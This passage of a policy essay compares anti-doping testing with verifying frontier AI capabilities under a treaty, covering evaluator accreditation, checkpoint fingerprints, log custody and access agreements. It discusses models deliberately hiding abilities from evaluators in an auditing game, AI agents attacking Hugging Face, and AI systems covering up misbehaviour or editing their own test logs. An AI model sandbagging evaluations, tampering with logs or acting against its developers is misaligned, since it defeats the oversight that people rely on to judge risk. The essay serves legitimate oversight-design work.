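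The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the blue team. The red team chose models and tests to defeat the blue team. The scoring encouraged extreme verdicts, since the blue team could win only by assigning at least 90% confidence that each underperformer was underperforming.

The game was too small to measure how often evaluators miss hidden abilities. Only two of the five models were underperforming, so even a perfect score would have proved little. An evaluator who catches such models half the time would catch both in one attempt out of four.

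### An examination for AI evaluators

Suppose a treaty set up an expert body to accredit evaluators. It could adapt the laboratory examination as follows:

1. It prepares models with known abilities that they do not show under ordinary testing, and mixes them with honest models that are as weak as they look. Some of the honest ones should look suspicious.
2. It states the smallest shortfall that an evaluator must find, which corresponds to sport's minimum required performance level. The auditing game's ten percentage points would be a reasonable starting figure.
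3. It sets a minimum elicitation effort. This would include a harness, a token budget, a check of the logs, and training on at least one correct demonstration of each kind of task.
4. It sets a required detection rate and a maximum rate of false alarms, and uses enough models to measure both.
5. It repeats the examination every year with new models, because both hiding and finding will improve.

The third step would have prevented the blue team's worst error in the second phase. An evaluator who had not completed the minimum effort would have to report the task as untested rather than report a low score as a negative result. The blue team had not trained Oak on hacking tasks, so under this rule it could not have cleared Oak.

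The fourth step determines how large the examination must be. An evaluator with a true detection rate of p finds all of n planted models with probability p^n. If the required rate is 90%, the body must plant enough models that an evaluator just below that rate would rarely find them all. With 29 planted models, the chance of that is about 4.7% (0.9^29), so a perfect score is good evidence that the evaluator meets the standard. If the body allows one miss, it needs 46 planted models.

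The body needs a similar number of honest models to show that the false-alarm rate is below 10%. An examination with 29 of each would use 58 models. The blue team spent 240 person-hours on five models, or 48 hours per model. At that rate, the examination would take about 2,800 person-hours, or about four months for a team of four. Tests with long tasks would take longer, but the number of models is not an obstacle in itself.

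Double-blind testing would be harder for AI models. An anti-doping laboratory handles thousands of samples a year, so a planted one doesn't stand out. Few companies build the most advanced models, and evaluators would know when to expect a new one. To disguise a planted model as a routine submission, the body would need a developer to agree to submit it under the developer's own name, and the model would have to be about as capable as that developer's real ones.

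**Accreditation tests can exclude weak AI evaluators, but passing one would prove less than it does in sport.** WADA can put the actual drug in a test sample, so a laboratory that finds it there should be able to find it in an athlete's urine. A model made to underperform as a test for evaluators only imitates one that underperforms of its own accord. An evaluator who misses the imitation should not be trusted with real cases, but one who catches it might still miss them. A model's low score should therefore remain open to challenge even when the evaluator is accredited.

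### Who checks the evaluators now

Nobody examines AI evaluators in this way. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how much an audit's conclusions can be relied on. At AAL-1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. At AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors would see more non-public information and assess the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

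These levels describe the audit and do not measure the auditor's skill. An evaluator could have full access to a company's models and records and still clear Cedar. Brundage and colleagues call for credible oversight of auditors, and for standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Access would also need to improve, since companies mostly set the terms on which outside evaluators work.

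The main US federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill would require independent audits, with duties that vary by developer size. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and Obernolte hoped for a November hearing. It could then become part of a combined bill eligible for a floor vote in December.

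The bill would also federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. According to Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026), some states have already named independent verification organisations in enacted laws. As introduced in California in 2025, AB 1405 provided for a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 for state-designated private bodies that would certify developers. A register identifies auditors but does not show whether they can find a hidden ability.

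The FRONTIER Act would go further and license the verifiers. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach, says that the government could revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". It praises the bill for not writing one testing method into law, because methods change quickly.

There is good reason to avoid prescribing methods, but verifiers could compete on methods and still have their results tested on the same planted models. Without such a test, the government might learn that a verifier was incompetent only after it had passed a dangerous model. WADA can discover a weak laboratory by sending it a blind sample, before any athlete is harmed.

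Freedman, who heads Fathom, and Hadfield argue that the field lacks a system that requires and rewards independent evaluation, rather than technical talent. They say that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and other organisations already have much of the expertise. The auditing game gives some reason to doubt this, since specialists with direct access to the models misjudged most of them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Commerce Department, is an obvious candidate to run the examination. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft from which the FRONTIER Act came would give the centre the formal authorisation from Congress that it lacks, and would authorise $100 million a year for three years.

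Under a treaty, however, each government would probably want its own institute to be an evaluator, and a rule on independence like the one in sport would make that difficult. WADA does not allow a laboratory to be connected to a government body responsible for sport performance, because such a body wants its athletes to win. A strict AI equivalent would bar institutes that belong to a ministry responsible for promoting the national AI industry. That could exclude the American centre and perhaps AISI, which is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

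## Who holds the sample, the laboratory and the records

Even a skilled evaluator will get the wrong answer if the developer supplies the wrong model or withholds the records that would explain a low score. Athletes have few chances to do anything similar because other people take charge of their samples within minutes.

### How a urine sample reaches the laboratory

The anti-doping organisation chooses when to test, usually without warning. Leading athletes must tell it where they will be for one hour of every day. Three missed tests or filing failures within 12 months are a violation, even if every sample the athlete gives is clean.

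A collection officer watches the athlete urinate. The athlete picks one of several sealed kits, pours the urine into the A and B bottles and closes them. Nobody should be able to reopen the bottles without leaving visible damage. The bottles carry a code number instead of a name, so the laboratory does not know whose urine it has. The laboratory checks the seals, analyses the A sample, stores the B sample and reports the result to the organisation that ordered the test and to WADA, which makes it harder for a national agency to drop a finding quietly.

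The athlete's only physical control over the sample is the closing of the bottles, in front of a witness.

### How a model reaches its evaluators

An AI developer controls nearly all the corresponding steps. It decides when outsiders may test a model and which checkpoint they see. OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since the launch of GPT-4. Early testing can catch problems before release. But if the company keeps training the model, the released version may be more capable than the one the evaluators saw.

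Evaluators usually send questions over the internet to a model on the developer's computers and get text back. They don't see which file produced the text, and nobody seals a copy of the model. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some evaluators now have days to study a new model instead of weeks. They often share one connection with other testers, and a cap on requests rules out large tests. The cap works like a small token budget, which can make a measured time horizon several times shorter.

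After an evaluation, the developer keeps the checkpoint and the logs, and can refuse access next time. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". An anti-doping laboratory does not depend on the goodwill of the athletes it tests.

### What a fingerprint of a checkpoint proves

Evaluators could at least use a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, to establish which model they tested. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, such as the one containing a model's weights. SHA-256, a common method, produces 256 bits however large the file, and changing a single bit of the file changes about half of the bits in the hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash, and the hash does not reveal the weights.

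A treaty could use fingerprints like this:

1. When the developer saves a checkpoint covered by the treaty, it calculates the fingerprint and lodges it with the treaty body, which records the date.
2. Before a test, the evaluator calculates the fingerprint of the weights on the machine that will run the test.
3. If the two match, the evaluator is testing the registered file.

In the hypothetical dispute over a nine-hour time horizon, the developer had updated its model since the test. A registered fingerprint would show which version was tested.

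An evaluator who has only an internet connection to the machine might receive the correct fingerprint from the developer but answers from a different model. One remedy is to keep a copy of the registered checkpoint in a secure place, rerun a random selection of the test questions on it with the same settings, and compare the outputs. If another model produced 5% of the original answers, a check of 59 random answers would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95^59). The comparison needs some tolerance, because identical weights can give slightly different outputs on different hardware.

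A fingerprint mismatch is harder to interpret than a match. Developers often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the file's fingerprint but barely changes the model's behaviour. Yet in the auditing game, training on one correct solution brought out an ability that a model had hidden. The treaty would need a behavioural test to decide when an altered checkpoint counts as a new model.

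The fingerprint of the weights also leaves out the harness and the safeguards. OpenAI (2026) says that some outside cyber evaluations deliberately use lowered safeguards to measure underlying capability, so they do not show how the public product behaves. This setup is right for deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. To check whether the developer has then added adequate safeguards, evaluators need the released configuration, which they do not always get. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a way round GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not verify the final configuration.

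Model fingerprints cannot help with a model that the developer never registered. The closest remedy in sport is requiring athletes to report where they will be. A treaty could similarly make it a violation not to register a checkpoint from a large training run, regardless of the model's capabilities. Inspectors would still need independent evidence that the run took place, such as records of computing use.

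### The terms on which evaluators get inside

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

Two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication and feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, though it reserves the right to approve reports from evaluators that are new to it. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

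Anthropic announced its terms for METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those in the middle tier can publish without it, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises each organisation's work.

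| Evaluator | What it examines, and with what access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices. Six staff have roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly. |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. | Anthropic must approve. |
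| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it. Six staff have four months, with selected checkpoints and training records. | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training. | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings. |
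| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and the company's monitoring. METR can sample checkpoints and read transcripts from the run. | OpenAI redacts confidential information first. |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of how well its models follow their intended values. | OpenAI redacts confidential information first. |

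The OpenAI agreements mostly concern misbehaviour and monitoring, and a treaty on capability thresholds would need different work, but their rules on evidence are useful precedents. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold information for being unfavourable. Outsiders would struggle to tell which reason applied, because details of how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and the best evidence of a problem.

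Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx said the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. No assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and as far as she could tell, only two of the four organisations are allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

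These terms are much better than those an outside tester with a capped internet connection gets, but they are still contracts the tested company negotiated with evaluators it chose. A treaty could copy the ban on suppressing unfavourable findings and METR's right to dispute redactions in public, but an expert body rather than the developer would have to choose the evaluator and rule on disputed redactions.

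### The dismissed researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. Early in October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack.

Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him, with no details and nothing in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. He denied leaking intellectual property. The three researchers said in their letter that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press'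 *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company also referred to a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described, without specifying it, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns.

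The public evidence does not settle who is right. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, other employees now have reason to be cautious about what they tell an evaluator, because they cannot tell exactly which disclosures were allowed.

The Code prohibits threatening or retaliating against anyone who reports doping to the authorities in good faith. A treaty should include a similar rule and a channel for staff to give inspectors confidential material. A company could then punish staff for leaking to a competitor but not for talking to an inspector.

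### Logs and training records

Evaluators inside an AI company can find evidence that a doping laboratory can't get from a sample. A urine test can detect a steroid but can't show who supplied it or whether a coach knew. Anti-doping agencies get that kind of evidence only occasionally, from witnesses, police or documents. USADA's 2012 case against the cyclist Lance Armstrong relied heavily on sworn testimony, including that of 15 riders.

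An AI developer's ordinary work produces records of this kind, showing which answers it rewarded in training, what it tested and how the model scored. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports John Steidley of Palisade Research as saying that training data and evaluation logs can show whether a developer trained a model to do well on a particular test, in this case a test of whether a model resists being shut down. The same records could show that a developer had rewarded a model for failing.

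A developer's own logs can settle a capability dispute. If they contain a sound test showing a nine-hour horizon within the treaty's budget, an outside score of seven hours no longer matters. The date of that test would also show when the developer knew of the capability.

An investigation at OpenAI in August showed the value of complete records. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had planned to spend two days investigating the Hugging Face attack. They needed six days over three visits. Reuters reports that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings but said the risk of deterring other developers from inviting investigators had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

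The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. Even then, the records may be unreliable, and not only because of the company. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said developers should protect their logging tools as critical security infrastructure. An AI agent with access to the right server might be able to edit the logs of its own test, which an athlete cannot do with a laboratory's files.

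### Russia controlled the laboratory too

Anti-doping laboratories have not always been independent, so the contrast with an AI developer that keeps everything does not always hold. In 2016, Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor working for WADA, reported that Russian officials had swapped urine samples at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi.

Grigory Rodchenkov, the head of the WADA-accredited laboratory in Moscow, also ran the laboratory at the Games and later became the main witness. Athletes in the scheme had given clean urine months earlier, which officials had frozen. At night, laboratory staff passed the sealed bottles through a hole in the wall into a room outside the secure area. Officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, took the B bottles away and returned them open. Staff then replaced the urine with the athlete's own clean urine and added salt or water to match the density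 the collection officer had recorded.

A DNA test would normally have matched, because the urine came from the right athlete, though it was collected on the wrong day. Similarly, a registered fingerprint can confirm that evaluators tested a genuine checkpoint, but not that the company is using it.

McLaren's investigators found physical traces of the swaps. Some bottle caps had scratches on the inside, some samples contained more salt than a human body could produce, and samples from two female ice hockey players contained male DNA.

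The IOC sanctioned 43 Russian athletes over doping at the Sochi Olympics. CAS decided 39 of their appeals on 1 February 2018 and upheld 28 of them in full, because it found insufficient evidence that those athletes had broken the rules. It confirmed violations in the other 11 cases but reduced the penalties. CAS said its task was to judge each athlete individually, not to decide whether a general scheme had existed. Its secretary general said the decisions did not declare the 28 innocent.

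The IOC could not rely on strict liability here, because that requires a positive sample and the swaps had removed the positive samples. It had to connect each athlete to the scheme by other means, and it could not do so for 28 of them. A developer that deleted a checkpoint could create the same difficulty. A tribunal might be certain that the company had a policy of concealment and still be unable to determine what a particular missing model could do.

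The Moscow laboratory's records caused a second dispute. For years the laboratory had reported positive results as negative when sports ministry officials wanted to protect the athlete, though its instruments had recorded the positives. WADA obtained a copy of the laboratory's database from a whistleblower in 2017. In January 2019, as a condition of the Russian anti-doping agency's return to good standing, WADA's experts copied the official version in Moscow. The two copies did not match. Someone had deleted or altered hundreds of suspicious results, in some cases only weeks or days before the handover, and planted messages that appeared to incriminate Rodchenkov.

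In December 2019, WADA declared the Russian agency non-compliant and proposed four years of sanctions, including a ban on Russia's name and flag at major events. A year later, CAS agreed that the agency had failed to deliver authentic data but cut the period to two years. The panel cited the limits of its powers, proportionality and the need to encourage a new generation of Russian athletes to take part in clean sport, but said its decision did not validate the conduct of the agency or the Russian authorities.

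An insider and a copy held outside Russia exposed the altered database. Digital fingerprints could help detect such changes without an insider. If the laboratory had sent WADA a fingerprint of its database every day, any later deletion would have produced a mismatch. AI developers could do the same with their test logs at little cost. The method only detects changes made after the fingerprint is taken, so it would miss a log that was false from the start.

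The Russian doping case weakens the claim that custody separates anti-doping from AI disputes, but it also shows that custody matters. When the accused side ran the laboratory, sport's ordinary procedures failed and investigators had to rely on a defector, scratched caps and a leaked file. AI developers normally hold the evidence, so a treaty would have to provide for that from the start.

### The presumption in favour of the laboratory

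Article 3.2.2 of the 2027 Code decides who has to prove that a laboratory made a mistake. New Zealand's version, from the Sport Integrity Commission, works in three stages:

1. The panel presumes that an accredited laboratory analysed and kept the sample as the International Standard for Laboratories requires.
2. The athlete can rebut this by proving, on a balance of probability, that the laboratory departed from the standard. The athlete must also show that the departure could reasonably have caused the adverse finding, which is an easier test than showing that it probably did.
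3. If the athlete manages both, the anti-doping organisation must prove to the panel's comfortable satisfaction that the departure did not cause the finding.

A laboratory mistake, even one described as "fundamental", does not help the athlete unless it could have produced the positive result. The same approach applies to a few errors outside the laboratory, such as mishandling a sample during collection or failing to tell the athlete when the B sample will be opened. If the athlete was not told, the organisation can meet its burden by showing that an independent witness watched the opening and analysis and saw nothing irregular.

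Under a separate rule, panels presume that a method approved by WADA is scientifically valid. An athlete who disputes this must first notify WADA, which has ten days from receiving the notice and case file to join the case.

Both rules would work for a high score from an accredited, independent AI evaluator. Suppose a model completes 70 of 100 tasks and the threshold is 50%. The developer proves that the answers to five tasks had leaked into the training data. Even if the model passed all five, removing them leaves 65 successes out of 95, or 68%, so the leak could not have caused the finding. If 45 answers had leaked, the remaining score could be as low as 25 out of 55, or 45%. The burden would then shift to the evaluator, who could meet it by rerunning the test with new tasks. A developer that challenged the harness would have to take its objection to the treaty's expert body, so that panels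 did not each make their own rules on elicitation.

The presumption that a laboratory followed the rules should not protect low AI scores. In sport it supports only findings against an athlete, and nobody needs a presumption to defend a negative test. A low AI score might release a developer from a burdensome duty, and when such a score is wrong, the usual reason is that the testers put in too little effort, which may not break any rule.

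### Whether a developer's own test could earn the presumption

There is a serious case for trusting developers, who know their models best and can spend far more on a test than an outsider with capped access. A treaty could require a company's internal evaluation team to pass the same examination and accreditation as an external one, register fingerprints and keep complete logs.

Accreditation would establish skill, but the doubt about developers concerns their interest in the outcome. The Moscow laboratory had passed WADA's tests and could find the drugs, yet it reported false negatives while it was accredited.

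Honest developers can also judge themselves too generously. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on the automation of AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the sample size, questions and framing of a staff survey that Anthropic relied on. METR objected to the reasoning, so an accurate test log would not have resolved the objection.

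A developer's low score should therefore never receive the presumption, even if the developer's team is accredited. A panel could still consider the score as ordinary evidence, and give it more weight if an independent evaluator watched the test or reran a random part of it. A developer's high score needs no presumption, because the Code accepts an athlete's admission as proof, and a company's report that its own model is above the threshold is close to an admission.

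### Refusing a test

In sport, refusing to give a sample is a violation with a standard ban of four years, the same as for a steroid, so the anti-doping organisation does not have to guess what the sample would have contained.

In September 2018, collectors came to the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang's home and took blood, but he challenged their credentials and would not let them leave with it. A guard then broke the casing of a blood vial with a hammer. A panel of the international swimming federation cleared Sun because of problems with the collectors' paperwork. The World Anti-Doping Agency appealed, and in 2020 the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) banned him for eight years for tampering. The Swiss Federal Tribunal annulled that award because of doubts about an arbitrator's impartiality, and a new CAS panel imposed a ban of four years and three months in 2021.

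The first CAS panel drew a distinction that would be useful for AI. An athlete can question the collectors' authority and leave the intact sample with them while a tribunal decides, but he cannot destroy it. A developer that believes inspectors have asked for something outside the treaty, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture, should have to place the disputed material under seal with a third party until the panel rules.

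The penalty for refusing a test must be at least as bad as the consequences of a positive result, or anyone who expects to fail will refuse. Since crossing a capability threshold creates a duty to apply safeguards and is not necessarily an offence, the natural equivalent is to treat a model as above the threshold until its developer allows the test. A developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards would then gain nothing by refusing, and one that believed its model was below the threshold could prove it by allowing the test.

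This is the easiest of sport's responses to withheld evidence to apply to AI disputes. Each request needs to be clear, naming a checkpoint and stating a budget. Inspectors also need a limit on how many requests they can make, because a rival government might otherwise use them to slow a competitor down or learn its secrets.

### Tampering with the evidence

The Code also punishes tampering, which covers intentional conduct that subverts the testing process, such as swapping urine or giving false documents to a panel. A similar rule could apply to AI developers, but intent would be hard to prove. Companies regularly delete old checkpoints and logs to save space, and a developer could describe the deletion of evidence as routine.

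A treaty should set retention periods and treat early deletion as a violation regardless of motive. Intent would affect only the size of the penalty. The same rule would cover an AI agent that altered its own logs. The developer would be responsible for the missing or altered record, much as an athlete is responsible for what enters their body, and investigators would not have to decide whether a person or a model had changed it.

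### Drawing conclusions from silence

A panel draws an adverse inference when it treats a party's refusal to give evidence as a sign that the evidence would have hurt that party's case. Sport's version is narrow. Under Article 3.2.5, a panel may draw an inference against an athlete who, after a request in reasonable time, refuses to attend the hearing and answer questions. The article does not mention an athlete who attends but withholds documents.

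The inference allowed in anti-doping cases would be too weak for AI disputes, where the most important evidence is in files. The rule on refused tests already deals with what the model can do, so a broader inference would mainly help the panel assign blame. If a developer withheld its internal test logs, for example, the panel could infer that the developer had known about a higher score. The inference should apply only to records that the treaty requires the developer to produce. If the treaty copied OpenAI's terms with Apollo, a developer could lawfully withhold material as intellectual property, and the panel would have no basis for holding that against it.

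International courts have been cautious about drawing inferences against governments that withhold evidence on grounds of secrecy. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Albania knew about the mines that had damaged two British warships in its waters. Because Albania alone controlled the area, the court let Britain rely more freely on indirect evidence, provided that it left no reasonable doubt. When Britain refused to produce certain naval orders on grounds of secrecy, the court drew no conclusion against it from the refusal.

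A government defending its leading AI company could claim secrecy in the same way, so the treaty would have to state in advance what a panel may infer from that claim. The treaty could also let a small group of cleared experts read secret logs and report only whether any test within the treaty's budget had exceeded the threshold.

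## Prohibited substances and capability thresholds

Cleared experts could report whether a secret test had exceeded a treaty's threshold only if the treaty defined that threshold precisely. Sport uses three kinds of rule to decide when a drug in a sample counts against an athlete. Under the best-known kind, any trace of the drug is enough. A threshold for an AI capability is more like the other two, which depend on the amount, because capability is a matter of degree.

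### Three kinds of doping rule

The any-trace rule covers most substances on the Prohibited List, including trenbolone, the steroid in Knighton's sample. The human body does not make trenbolone, so any trenbolone in a sample came from outside the body.

Better instruments have made this rule harsher, since laboratories can now detect amounts too small to help an athlete. WADA has responded by setting minimum reporting levels for some substances, below which laboratories do not report a finding, as Duffy, Henderson and O’Brien (2023) explain in *The regulation of threshold levels for prohibited substances*. By 2022 more than 30 substances had such a level, often because athletes can take in traces from contaminated medicines or meat. The list included clenbuterol, which some farmers have used to fatten livestock, but not trenbolone. WADA (2025) has since issued reporting rules for clomifene,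 a fertility drug that can reach people through poultry and eggs.

WADA sets concentration limits for eight drugs that come from outside the body: the asthma drugs salbutamol and formoterol, four stimulants, morphine, and a breakdown product of cannabis. An athlete may have a legitimate reason to take some of them, so a finding depends on the amount.

The third kind of rule covers substances that the body also makes, such as growth hormone and human chorionic gonadotropin (hCG), a pregnancy hormone that men produce in small amounts. Because finding some hCG in a man's urine does not prove doping, WADA measures a reference population and sets a limit that natural levels should almost never exceed.

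Such a limit depends on the test method as well as the substance. WADA's *Izšķiršanas robežas apstiprinātā sliekšņa vielu daudzuma noteikšanai* (2019), the Latvian version of an older technical document, sets the limit for hCG at 5 international units per litre for antibody tests and 2 for mass spectrometry.

Laboratories can sometimes distinguish the synthetic form of a substance from the natural one, which avoids the question of amount. The isotope test on Landis's urine did this, so his judges did not have to decide how much testosterone was normal. When the evidence is less clear, a laboratory may report an atypical finding, which calls for investigation before anyone alleges doping. The World Anti-Doping Agency amended the Code in 2019 to allow such reports for certain substances that the body makes.

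### Capability as an amount

All modern language models can explain some biology and write some code, so a rule against any trace of these abilities would cover every model on the market. High ability also has legitimate uses, as the asthma drug salbutamol does. A threshold therefore has to specify an amount.

Capability thresholds for biological weapons also resemble the rules for growth hormone, because they concern what a model adds to the ability people already have. A novice with a search engine can learn some laboratory technique without AI, so the test is whether the model takes the novice well beyond that.

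The comparison fails over time because the baseline for AI capability changes. Natural growth hormone levels in healthy adults stay much the same from year to year, so WADA can keep using its reference data. The help available to a novice, however, changes with every release of a free model. A new model might add a great deal compared with a search engine but nothing compared with last year's models. A treaty would have to fix the date and content of the baseline. Otherwise, each release would raise it and make the next model look harmless.

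A few thresholds could work more like the any-trace rule. If a treaty required safeguards for any model that can break into a specified, well-defended test network, one verified success would be enough to trigger the requirement. Most of the abilities that worry governments are less clear-cut.

### What a model adds in the laboratory

A laboratory can identify salbutamol without knowing what it does for a cyclist, but a threshold based on what a model helps people do requires evidence about people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such evidence from a randomised trial of 153 participants with little laboratory experience.

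Of the participants, 76 had ordinary internet access, and the other 77 also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a list of goals but no protocols. The people who judged success did not know which group each participant was in.

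The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce this difference (P = 0.759), and so few people succeeded that the trial could have missed a large effect in either direction.

Other results tended to favour the AI group. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of conventional significance (P = 0.059). The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than the outcome they had registered in advance.

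The participants' skill in using the models affected the result. In molecular cloning, models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and novices struggled to get accurate answers from them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. More experienced users might have gained more from the same models, so the trial measured the combined effect of the model, the user and the available alternatives.

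Suppose a treaty required safeguards for any model that at least doubled a novice's chance of success. If the uncertainty in the combined estimate is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the true effect on a typical task is a doubling or more. If the treaty required proof with 95% confidence, an accuser who had to show that a developer's models met the threshold would lose, and so would a developer who had to show that they fell short.

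A larger trial could narrow this range. It would need about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate on the main outcome. Trial results also lag behind model releases. This trial ended in August 2025, and the companies had released newer models by February 2026, the date on the paper.

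### Deciding the effect in advance

Anti-doping authorities avoid this problem by deciding what a drug does before anyone tests an athlete. WADA can put a substance on the Prohibited List if it meets two of three criteria: it can improve performance, it can endanger health, or its use violates the spirit of sport. An athlete cannot argue at a hearing that the substance should not be on the list.

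This helps prosecutors, because the evidence about a substance's effects is often weak. Duffy and colleagues point out that for some substances nobody knows what quantity improves performance, and that researchers cannot ethically run the trials that would show it. Sport has therefore moved the question of effects from the hearing to the committee that writes the list, without solving the problem of measuring them.

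Several of the List's categories cover unnamed substances whose chemical structure or biological effects are similar to those of the named ones, so the List is not purely chemical either. In a case under one of these clauses, the laboratory still has to find a molecule, but the lawyers may argue about what it does.

Members of an AI treaty could also agree in advance that a certain score on a named test triggers the duty, whether or not the model tested would help a particular novice. Disputes would then be about the model's score, which a panel can settle much faster than a question about human behaviour.

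A test may be a poor guide to the danger it stands for. Models in 2025 did very well on written biology tests, yet Hong and colleagues found no significant gain in the laboratory. The treaty's expert body would need the power to change the tests without renegotiating the treaty, just as WADA revises the List every year.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project publicly accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI had classified the model as its first to reach its threshold for "high" cybersecurity risk.

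The accusation had legal force because of SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Nolan (2026) set out both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

The disputed safeguards protect against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said that high cyber risk alone was enough to require them. OpenAI replied that they are necessary only when the model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for a long time. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and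 found no ambiguity.

The two sides also disagreed about measurement. OpenAI said the model had not shown long-range autonomy on substitute tests and that its internal experts agreed, but it also said it had no definitive way to assess this ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of autonomous work.

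California's Attorney General would not confirm or deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February, so her report leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law.

Sport has had its own disputes over wording. In 1995 CAS heard the case of Bill Quigley, an American skeet shooter who had tested positive for ephedrine after taking a medicine. The shooting federation argued for strict liability, but its rules defined doping partly by the aim of improving performance. The panel cleared Quigley, reasoning that a federation that wants strict liability must state it clearly so that athletes can predict how the rules will apply to them.

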